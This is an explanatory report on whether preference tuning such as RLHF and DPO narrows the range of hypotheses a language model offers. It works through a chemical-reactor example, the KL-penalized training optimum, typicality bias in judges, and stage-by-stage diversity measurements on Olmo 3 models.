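# Does preference tuning reduce a model's willingness to entertain unusual hypotheses?

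## What the question means, and how an assistant is trained

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers gather pairs of answers to the same request, a person or another model picks the better answer in each pair, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers like the preferred ones more often. This makes models more helpful and easier to talk to. But if judges tend to pick the explanation they already half expected, the model could stop offering explanations that are unusual but possible, and anyone who relies on it to diagnose a fault would see only the familiar ones.

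Suppose a chemical reactor is running hotter than its operators expected, and one of them asks a language model why. The model has not yet had preference tuning. When asked many times, it names a faulty sensor 70% of the time, a blocked coolant pump 20%, an impure reagent 8%, and the start of a runaway reaction 2%. (In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the chemistry, which then releases more heat.) These percentages are how often the model gives each answer, and they may differ from its credences, the probabilities it assigns to the four causes. A model could put the chance of a runaway at 10% and still name the sensor nearly every time, because the sensor is the best single guess.

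### Four ways to entertain a hypothesis

"Entertaining" the runaway hypothesis could mean proposing it without a hint from the operator, giving it reasonable credence once someone has raised it, pursuing it (say, by asking for a reading from a second thermometer), or mentioning it explicitly in the reply to the operator. A model can do some of these and not others. For example, it might raise the runaway in its working notes, judge it improbable, and leave it out of the answer.

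Philosophers of science drew some of these distinctions long before language models existed. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan separated the question of whether to accept a theory from that of whether to work on it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) takes up his distinction and quotes his list of the stances scientists adopt: "accepting, rejecting, pursuing, and entertaining". Acceptance depends on evidence that the theory is true, or at least good enough to treat as true. The paper's account of pursuit starts from Peter Achinstein's definition, which covers stating a hypothesis precisely, applying it to new areas and testing its consequences, but expressly leaves out believing the hypothesis, or even believing it probable.

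Scientists have often pursued theories without accepting them. Whitt (1990, online 2023) recounts in *Theory Pursuit* that many nineteenth-century chemists put their research effort into Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it. Barseghyan and Shaw (2017) give string theory as a present-day case in *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates*. They argue that acceptance and pursuit are logically independent, and they call the opposite of pursuit "neglect", which is different from disbelief.

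Philosophers have proposed different rules for when it is rational to pursue an idea one thinks improbable. Laudan's own rule favoured whichever research tradition was solving problems fastest. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) criticizes that rule with cognitive science in mind. Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh the resources an idea would take to pursue against its benefits. They follow Charles Peirce, who complained that there are far too many hypotheses and that each takes a lot of resources to test. Their benefits are scientific ones, such as explanatory power, but the same weighing suits the reactor example. A second thermometer reading takes a minute and a missed runaway could destroy the plant, so a 2% chance of a runaway is ample reason to look, and a model that correctly thought one improbable could still be wrong to neglect it.

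Proposing hypotheses raises a separate difficulty, which the philosopher Kyle Stanford named the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often reach a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory was among those they considered. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford cites the succession of theories of motion from Aristotle through Descartes and Newton to the present. The evidence available when each theory was accepted also supported its successors, which nobody had yet thought of. He infers that today's theories probably have such rivals too.

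Many philosophers resist that inference. Philip Kitcher replies, in effect, that a rival can threaten our confidence only once somebody has produced it. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) defends another objection, that individual scientists can fail to think of an alternative without science as a whole failing. *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford, 2015) answers this second objection by arguing that scientific communities have become more conservative, because researchers now depend on their colleagues' approval for jobs and grants. Its evidence includes an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious studies of conventional treatments above equally well-supported fictitious studies of unorthodox ones.

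However the argument about physics is settled, a reasoner cannot weigh or test a cause it never thinks of, and its confidence in the other candidates can be high even when one is missing. *HypoSpace* (2025), a benchmark that asks models for sets of hypotheses when the data fit more than one, cites Stanford's book on this problem. The appeal to the community seems weaker for language models than for scientists, because the hypotheses that many people get from the same model are not independent.

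Some older AI systems kept these activities in separate parts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot scientist for yeast genetics that represented competing hypotheses in logic, selected and ran experiments to distinguish among them, and revised their probabilities. An engineer can check whether such a system lacks a hypothesis or merely gives it a low probability. A language model has no explicit list of hypotheses to inspect. Observers usually have only its text, and preference judges usually see only the final reply, so preference tuning acts most directly on reporting. Any effect on proposing, credence or pursuit has to be inferred.

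### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Post-training is everything developers do to it afterwards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence unusually fully, because the Allen Institute for AI releases the data and intermediate models for its Olmo 3 family. The base model trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), then on 100 billion more that the developers selected to improve its mathematics, code and general knowledge. Post-training has three main stages.

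Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. If most of the examples about overheating equipment begin by suggesting a sensor check, the model learns to begin that way too.

The next stage is preference tuning, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes how developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used in Olmo 3, drops the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Both methods train on comparisons, so an answer that mentions the runaway reaction becomes more likely only if judges prefer such answers to the alternatives.

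The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Human preferences don't enter directly, but this training can favor an equally narrow range of answers. If the answer key for the reactor problem says "faulty sensor", an answer that gives any of the other three causes gets no reward.

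Comparing a base model with a finished assistant shows only the combined effect of these training stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the stages separately for the smaller Olmo 3 models. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. A large fall in that difference is known as diversity collapse. In the Think models, which reason at length before they answer, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO a further 4%. In the Instruct models, which answer directly, SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. Someone who compared only the base and final models could easily have attributed the whole loss to preference tuning.

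Even these figures do not isolate the effect of a single method, because the two lines used different data and the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT. DPO's small share in the Think line may only mean that little was left to remove after SFT.

The stages also overlap. Olmo 3's base model is already trained on instructions and written-out reasoning late in its initial training, so it is not a pure predictor of found text. The example answers for SFT often come from other companies' finished models. Olmo 3 Think learned from the outputs of two reasoning models, while *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, names DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 as its main sources. A model that imitates such answers could pick up habits that its teacher got from preference tuning. Part of the loss at SFT might then be an indirect effect of preference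 tuning, and a stage-by-stage comparison would not reveal it.

Developers also order and combine the training stages differently. Three of the six K2-Horizon models went through SFT after reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) puts DPO before reinforcement learning because preference pairs teach things like output format more efficiently. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning stage that mixes RLHF with verifiers and task success, so comparing the model before and after that stage could not separate the effect of people's preferences from the effect of rewarding correct answers.

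A clean test would take two copies of the same model, train only one on preferences, and sample both with the same settings. The settings matter because temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, affects the variety of the output by itself. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0.

### How to measure variety

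Two replies can describe the same cause in different words, so counting distinct texts doesn't show how many different causes a model proposes. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard division of diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). The reactor answers fall into four categories and are poorly balanced, since 70% of them name the sensor.

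Entropy captures the first two of these. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that name cause $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

The entropy is zero when every answer names the same cause and highest when all causes are equally frequent. For the reactor, it is about 0.85. Raising $e$ to that power gives 2.34, which is easier to interpret. It means the model's answers are as varied as if they were spread evenly over 2.34 causes. Four equally frequent causes would score 4.

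Entropy can be calculated only after someone has sorted the answers into causes. A common way to avoid this step is to have a program turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then average the distance over all pairs of answers. The Olmo 3 percentages above are based on this average. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out that the average rises more slowly as variety grows. If any two different causes count as distance 1, the average is 0.75 for four equally frequent causes and only 0.875 for eight. Su and colleagues compared 21 measures based on embeddings and found that several did better than the average distance on all three components.

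Friedman and Dieng's own measure, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of distinct answers. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of answers, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. The calculation divides the table by the number of answers, finds its eigenvalues (numbers that summarize how many independent directions the answers spread over), and applies the entropy formula to those in place of the $p_i$. Raising $e$ to the result gives the score. Ten answers score 10 if they are all unrelated and 1 if they are identical, while two answers with a similarity of one half score about 1.75. If the four reactor causes count as wholly unrelated, the score is again 2.34. For Olmo 3, both the Vendi score and the average distance fall after training. Karouzos and colleagues found that the score fell from about 3.4 effective answers in the base model to about 1.8 in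 the finished ones.

A single score can still hide the loss of the most important answer. Suppose training removes the runaway reaction and gives its 2% to the sensor. The effective number falls from 2.34 to 2.14. If training instead shifts the shares to 75, 17, 6 and 2, the runaway reaction keeps its 2%, but the effective number is almost the same, at 2.15. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers a partial remedy, a family of scores with an adjustable order, where lower orders give more weight to rare items. At order 0.5, losing the runaway reaction lowers the score from 2.92 to 2.49, a fall of 15%, compared with 9% for the ordinary score. None of these scores measures the quality of the answers. Adding an implausible answer, such as blaming the heat on the phase of the moon, would increase the measured variety, so Friedman and Dieng advise using a measure of quality alongside their score.

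### A lost ability or a narrower default

Suppose an operator asks a preference-tuned model about the reactor a hundred times, and it never mentions a runaway. The strong form of the claim is that the model has lost the ability to consider one, so no prompt and no realistic number of repeats will get it to raise the possibility or think it through. The weak form is that only the default answer has narrowed, and the model would mention a runaway again if asked for less obvious causes.

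The hundred answers are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, or even to show that anything changed. If the model still named the runaway in 2% of its answers, there would be about a 13% chance that none of a hundred answers named it. With 16 answers, the chance would be 72%.

An experiment in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) shows what the weak form could look like. A model proposed explanations for peer reviewers' decisions in four rounds of five. It began with stock considerations such as theoretical rigor. When later prompts pushed it beyond common ideas, it offered rarer hypotheses that could account for decisions the earlier ones had left unexplained. The model could therefore produce unusual explanations, but it did so late and when asked. The experiment doesn't establish whether tuning caused this order, since a base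 model might well start with common explanations too.

There is also no sharp boundary between the two forms. If tuning left the runaway in only one answer in 10,000, a researcher with a large computing budget could still find it, but the operator would effectively never see it. Even a much milder narrowing matters to an operator who reads one answer and goes to replace the sensor.

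## Theory: what the training objective does to rare answers

RLHF and DPO both optimize an objective with an explicit formula, so we can calculate what a perfectly tuned model would do with the 2% of reactor answers that name a runaway reaction. The result depends mostly on how much less judges like that answer than the others, and on how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model.

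To keep the calculation short, we assume that every reply names exactly one cause and each cause has only one wording. The probability of answer $y$ is $\pi_0(y)$ before preference tuning and $\pi(y)$ afterwards, and its reward is $r(y)$. Before tuning, the probabilities are 70% for the sensor, 20% for the pump, 8% for the reagent and 2% for the runaway.

### Reward with a penalty for change

If training only maximized the average reward, the best possible model would always give the highest-scoring answer, because sometimes giving a lower-scoring one would reduce the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a flawless reward model and a perfect search through the possible answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of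 Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that split the judges 51 to 49. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, so a model that maximizes reward gives that answer every time.

RLHF counters this with a KL penalty, which punishes the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. Training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

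The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as the two sets move apart. The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that divergence. The divergence would be $\ln(1/0.7)$, or 0.36, for a model that always named the sensor, and $\ln 50$, or 3.91, for one that always named the runaway. The penalty is therefore smaller for specializing in an answer that was already common than for specializing in a rare one.

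The best $\pi$ follows from a short argument. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise $J$, so the derivative of $J$ with respect to $\pi(y)$ must be the same for every answer. That derivative is $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)) - \beta$. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

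where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same steps in full. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that there is no other maximum: any other model falls short of the best score by exactly β times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

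The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory. In this section, a small β means a weak penalty, which lets training move the model further toward high-reward answers. Physicists usually write β for the inverse of this quantity.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior. This explains why penalized training can keep much of the original variety, since Bayesian updating does not discard a hypothesis just because another is more probable. But the reward reflects which answers judges like, so a low reward for the runaway answer is not evidence about the temperature of the reactor.

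### How small preferences grow

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio. If two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays the same, whatever the value of β. The researchers consider this a defect because they want training to make every good answer common, and equal rewards never help a rare good answer catch up with a common one. But the result is reassuring about whether tuning *reduces* the supply of unusual hypotheses, since the runaway answer would keep its 2% if judges liked all four reactor answers equally.

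The problem arises when rewards are unequal, because the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001, a reward advantage of only 0.1 makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. Preference tuning usually uses a stronger penalty; Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give a typical β of 0.01 to 0.1.

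If β is 0.1, the top of that range, and the runaway answer receives a reward 0.5 lower than each of the other three, its weight shrinks by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. Its share falls from 2% to 0.014%, so the operator would see it about once in 7,300 replies.

A gap of 0.5 sounds like a strong dislike, but it is a mild one. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

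$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(a)-r(b)))} .$$

A reward gap of 0.5 means judges choose the other answer over the rare one 62% of the time. The 38% of votes that favor the rare answer do almost nothing to keep the model giving it.

Slocum and colleagues prove this over-representation of the majority for both RLHF and DPO. If a share $p$ of judges prefers one of two answers, the optimal probability of giving that answer is proportional to $\pi_0\, p^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the two answers are equally likely before tuning. When 80% of judges prefer one and β is 0.1, the tuned model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. The 51 to 49 split becomes about 60 to 40 at β = 0.1, and about 98 to 2 at β = 0.01. The model's answers match the judges' split only at β = 1.

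One of their examples resembles hypothesis generation. Suppose that 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If the model used both methods equally often before tuning and β = 0.1, the tuned model would try coordinates in fewer than 2% of its attempts, even on a problem that can be solved only with coordinates.

Xiao and colleagues reject poor reward models and overlong training as explanations for such results. The skew appears even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and stopping training early cannot remove it entirely, because the target itself is skewed.

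Exaggerating the majority view can be useful, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. If judges disagree only because some of them make random mistakes, exaggeration filters out those mistakes, as a majority vote would. This defence is good when most judges know the answer, but it is much weaker for the reactor, where no judge can tell from the text alone which fault is present. A minority vote for the runaway need not be a mistake in that case.

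The gap could also arise without any bias against unusual ideas. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models by adding the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at identifying it fell by 22.6% on average. An honest reply about an improbable cause nearly always needs a hedge, while "the sensor is faulty" can do without one. Training on such a reward model could therefore suppress the runaway answer just because it is hedged.

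### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more systematic source of reward gaps. They argue that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and so prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Their measure of how typical a text is comes from the starting model itself, because a model trained to predict text gives higher probability to more conventional wording. The reward then has two parts:

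$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum turns the second part into another power of the old probability:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With equal true rewards and α = β, the exponent is 2. Squaring 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 and rescaling gives the shares in the middle column below. The last column shows the shares with no typicality bias and a reward 0.5 lower for the runaway.

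| Cause named | Before tuning | Typicality bias, α = β | Runaway reward 0.5 lower, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | 70% | 91.3% | 71.4% |
| Blocked pump | 20% | 7.5% | 20.4% |
| Impure reagent | 8% | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| Runaway reaction | 2% | 0.07% | 0.014% |

Typicality bias reduces the runaway from one answer in 50 to one in about 1,340. It also reduces variety among the other causes, lowering the effective number of causes from 2.34 to 1.40. The targeted penalty makes the runaway even rarer but leaves the effective number at 2.16. A researcher who measured only overall variety would therefore conclude that typicality bias is worse, even though the targeted penalty is worse for anyone worried about an explosion.

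To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured each answer's typicality as the probability of its text under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted α from how well the difference in typicality predicted which answer people had rated more helpful.

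The estimates of α were 0.57 with the Llama scores and 0.65 with the GLM scores, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A one-standard-deviation advantage in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being the more helpful one by 1.42 to 1.47. Moving from one standard deviation below the average typicality difference to one above it raised the answer's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 to 0.49.

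*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check on five smaller base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 made the judgments in one dataset, so AI judges may lean the same way as people. However, this check did not control for correctness, so some of the agreement could arise because good answers are also more probable.

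The HelpSteer result is better evidence, but two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and conventional prose is often clearer. Part of α may therefore reflect a real advantage that the correctness rating doesn't measure. If the rest is a true bias, collecting more judgments will not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it.

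The bias of 0.57 can't be put straight into the formula above, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the HelpSteer estimate uses the average per token. If the reward depends on that average, the exponent for an answer of $L$ tokens becomes $1 + \alpha/(\beta L)$. With α = 0.57, β = 0.1 and answers 100 tokens long, the exponent is about 1.06, and the runaway falls only from 2% to 1.7%. Using 0.57 in the original formula would give an exponent of 6.7 and make the runaway almost disappear.

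Unusual answers can still become much less likely if their word-to-word phrasing is also less conventional. Suppose the runaway answer is one standard deviation less typical than the other three on the HelpSteer scale. Odds of 1.42 correspond to a reward gap of 0.35. At β = 0.1, that gap cuts the answer's weight by a factor of 33, which lowers its probability from 2% to 0.06%.

Much of the effect therefore depends on wording, and an unusual hypothesis does not always come in unusual words. Suppose each cause can be worded in more than one way. The sensor's 70% is spread over 700 phrasings at 0.1% each, while the runaway's 2% consists of two stock phrases at 1% each. Sharpening by squaring these probabilities lowers the ratio of sensor answers to runaway answers from 35:1 to 3.5:1. The example is contrived, and I expect familiar causes to have the more familiar wordings in most cases, but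 the mathematics does not guarantee it.

### What happens on the way to the optimum

The formula describes a perfectly trained model with a KL penalty. Real training rarely reaches that optimum, and without a penalty it can eliminate good answers along the way.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze training that pursues average reward alone. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average. In an idealized version of training with very small steps, they show that

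$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j .$$

An answer's push is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so common answers get larger pushes. Suppose the sensor, pump and runaway answers each earn a reward of 1 and the reagent answer earns 0. The average reward is 0.92, so each of the three good answers has an advantage of 0.08. The sensor answer's push is 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.056, while the runaway answer's is 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016. The sensor answer gains more probability although the two are equally good, and that gain makes its next push larger still.

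Sinha and colleagues tested this on a grid with four equally rewarding regions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm still put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. They describe collapse as unavoidable even when rewards are equal. That claim is too strong when *every* answer earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero and, by their own equation, the probabilities don't change.

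A KL penalty counteracts this feedback, and at the penalized optimum, equally rewarded answers return to the probability ratio they had before training. The feedback therefore matters most when the penalty weight β is zero or tiny. Dymetman cites recent work on RLVR that drops the penalty, so this feedback may cause more collapse in RLVR than in preference tuning.

Dymetman points out that training can reduce variety even with a penalty, because a real network may be unable to represent the ideal set of probabilities. Training then leads to the best set the network can represent. In his small example, three of five possible answers are correct, and the ideal model would give those three 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. He compares this ideal with two imperfect models. The first stays close to those percentages but is wrong 7% of the time. The second is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the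 same correct answer in 88% of its replies. Once β drops below about 0.06, the second model scores better on the training objective, because its small gain in correctness outweighs its large loss of variety.

Probabilities must add up to one, so when DPO makes a rejected answer less likely, other outputs must become more likely, and the DPO objective does not control which ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect": when training keeps pushing down an answer that is already very improbable, the freed probability can go to outputs that were already common, while unrelated alternatives also become less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which even the preferred answers lost probability during DPO. The effect was stronger when the rejected answer was improbable before training.

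In the reactor example, training on a pair in which the sensor answer beat the runaway answer could also lower the probability of the impure-reagent answer, though no judge had compared that answer with anything. In practice, DPO can therefore lower the probability of rare answers more than the optimum implies. Training that stops early can lower it less, since the probabilities have moved only part of the way toward the optimum.

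### When the same formula favors rare answers

The exponential is never zero, so an answer that was possible before tuning remains possible at the optimum. For this reason, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same mathematics as a guarantee against collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion because they ask whether good answers are common, and a positive probability can be too small to be useful. The runaway answer's probability of one in 7,300, for example, still satisfies the guarantee.

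The formula amplifies whatever judges prefer and does not penalize an answer for being rare. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a rare answer becomes as likely as a common one when its reward is higher by β times the difference between their log-probabilities before tuning. They checked this rule in a simulation with two good answers, where the rarer one earned a reward of 1.0 and the more common one 0.75. Under the rule, the rarer answer should become the more likely one once β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

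At β = 0.1, the runaway answer becomes as likely as the sensor answer if its reward is 0.36 higher, which corresponds to judges choosing it over the sensor answer 59% of the time. Safety engineers might well judge that way. If there is also typicality bias of the same strength as β, the runaway answer's advantage in true reward must be twice as large, but the direction of the effect can still reverse.

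The calculation has so far assumed that each reply names only one cause, but a reply can name several. Suppose the starting model lists all four causes in 1% of its replies, and judges prefer such a list to any single-cause reply 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a list over a single-cause reply by $3^{10}$, about 59,000, so lists make up 99.8% of the tuned model's replies. The share of replies that mention the runaway rises from about 3% to nearly 100%, which would be an improvement for an operator worried about one. But because the replies are now almost identical, a comparison of repeated answers would show a severe collapse in diversity.

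Whether judges reward thorough lists or confident single answers depends on the judges and their instructions, so it can't be derived from theory. The results of real training vary accordingly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' outputs are *more* varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

The theory also doesn't describe credence, since every quantity in it is the probability of producing a text. But if tuning sharpens the output, answer frequencies become a less useful guide to what the model believes. Korbak and colleagues note that the output probabilities of large base models tend to be well calibrated, so they can be used to measure uncertainty, and that collapse would destroy this measure. Slocum and colleagues likewise expect the optimum to produce high confidence in almost every answer, right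 or wrong.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts that called for an even spread over several options, though such models can describe that spread. For some prompts, the favored option was over a million times as probable as its rival. The paper attributes this to post-training for instruction following, a broader category than preference tuning.

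## Controlled comparisons: models before and after each training stage

Some developers release checkpoints, copies of a model from the end of each training stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and find the stage at which the answers start to resemble one another. They need these comparisons because the effect of preference tuning depends on what judges actually reward and how far training moves a model, which they can't determine from theory.

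### Early disagreement about the cause

In 2022 an online writer called janus suggested that RLHF pushes a model toward a particular kind of text whatever the prompt, a pattern known as mode collapse. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, acknowledged that RLHF had lowered the entropy of some models. But it found the pattern less clear than most readers believed, and no strong argument that RLHF should cause more mode collapse than other kinds of fine-tuning.

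*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of the base model LLaMA 7B, both trained to summarize Reddit posts. One had only SFT, on about 120,000 posts with summaries. The other started from that SFT model and went through RLHF, with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons and β set to 0.05. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of a given post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning.

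The two versions share the same SFT, so this difference comes from RLHF. The experiment doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed, because the comparison left out the base model.

Kirk and colleagues also measured logical variety, using a separate model to classify whether sentences from two answers contradict or imply each other. The two versions were about equally varied on this measure. The measure is relevant to the reactor example because a reply blaming the sensor contradicts one blaming the pump, while two descriptions of a faulty sensor don't contradict each other. But good summaries of the same post should agree, so there was little disagreement for RLHF to remove in this task.

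Summaries of *different* posts also became slightly more alike after RLHF. To check whether the reward model's preferences alone could explain this, the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, with no further training. The chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as the SFT model's own, so the training itself must contribute to the similarity.

Two of their results fit less well. In initial tests on general instructions, such as requests for advice, they saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models. They suspect this is because their measures suit short texts and RLHF models tend to write longer answers. They also tried raising β, which should have preserved more variety, but the summaries became worse and *less* varied. This suggests that the trained models were some way from the theoretical optimum, so the theory's exact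 percentages are poor forecasts for a real model.

In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguished the spread of probability over the next token at each step from the variety among finished answers. A model might split its probability between "sensor" and "pump" at one word and be nearly certain of every other word. Its average uncertainty per token would be tiny, yet its answers would name two different faults. In the experiment, SFT and reward-based training affected the two kinds of variety differently, so researchers who measure different kinds can attribute a loss of variety to different stages.

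*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested two generations of OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, on a story-writing task and found that DPO reduced variety more than any other training stage. Other researchers attributed the loss of variety in reasoning tasks to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues objected that all of this work compared training methods without separating their effects from those of the training data.

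### Three lines from one base model

Their own comparison, whose main results for SFT and DPO appeared earlier, covers 13 checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model. Besides the Think and Instruct lines, it includes six RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

Across 15 tasks, the finished Think model kept an average of 38% of the base model's variety in meaning, and the finished Instruct model kept 34%. The RL-Zero models kept 93%. The final reinforcement learning stage made little difference on average, adding 4 points of variety in the Think line and removing 5 in the Instruct line.

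The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because training changed them so little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On creative writing, an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only half the time. The RL-Zero figure may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that SFT and preference tuning reduce variety. It seems strong partly because Olmo's reinforcement learning uses no KL penalty, the condition under which theory predicts the worst collapse.

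How much variety a model kept also depended on the reward. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and one rewarded for code that passes tests kept 88%. A pass-or-fail program test accepts fewer answers than a rule about length or layout.

The results also differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table below gives the Instruct line's losses, calculated from the scores Karouzos and colleagues report for each checkpoint.

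| Task | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7% | −48% | −12% | 33% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | −37% | −44% | 0% | 18% |
| Contested social questions (PRISM) | −65% | −11% | −1% | 22% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −39% | +21% | −37% | 45% |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | −73% | −4% | 0% | 23% |

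Of these tasks, TruthfulQA comes closest to weighing rival explanations, because it asks about things that many people have false beliefs about. In the Instruct line, SFT preserved nearly all the variety on TruthfulQA, and DPO then removed about half. On program writing, DPO caused almost none of the loss. In the Think line, SFT alone removed about two thirds of the variety on TruthfulQA.

DPO halved the variety in meaning but left the answers about as logically distinct as before. On TruthfulQA, the same answers scored 0.97 on the logical measure for the base model, 0.88 after the Instruct line's SFT and 0.91 after DPO, where 0 means that the answers imply one another and values above 1 mean that they tend to contradict one another. DPO may have made the replies similar in topic and manner while their claims still differed. But the measure pairs the first sentence of one answer with the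 first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. In long answers, such pairs are often about different things, and unrelated sentences score close to 1 whether or not the answers agree.

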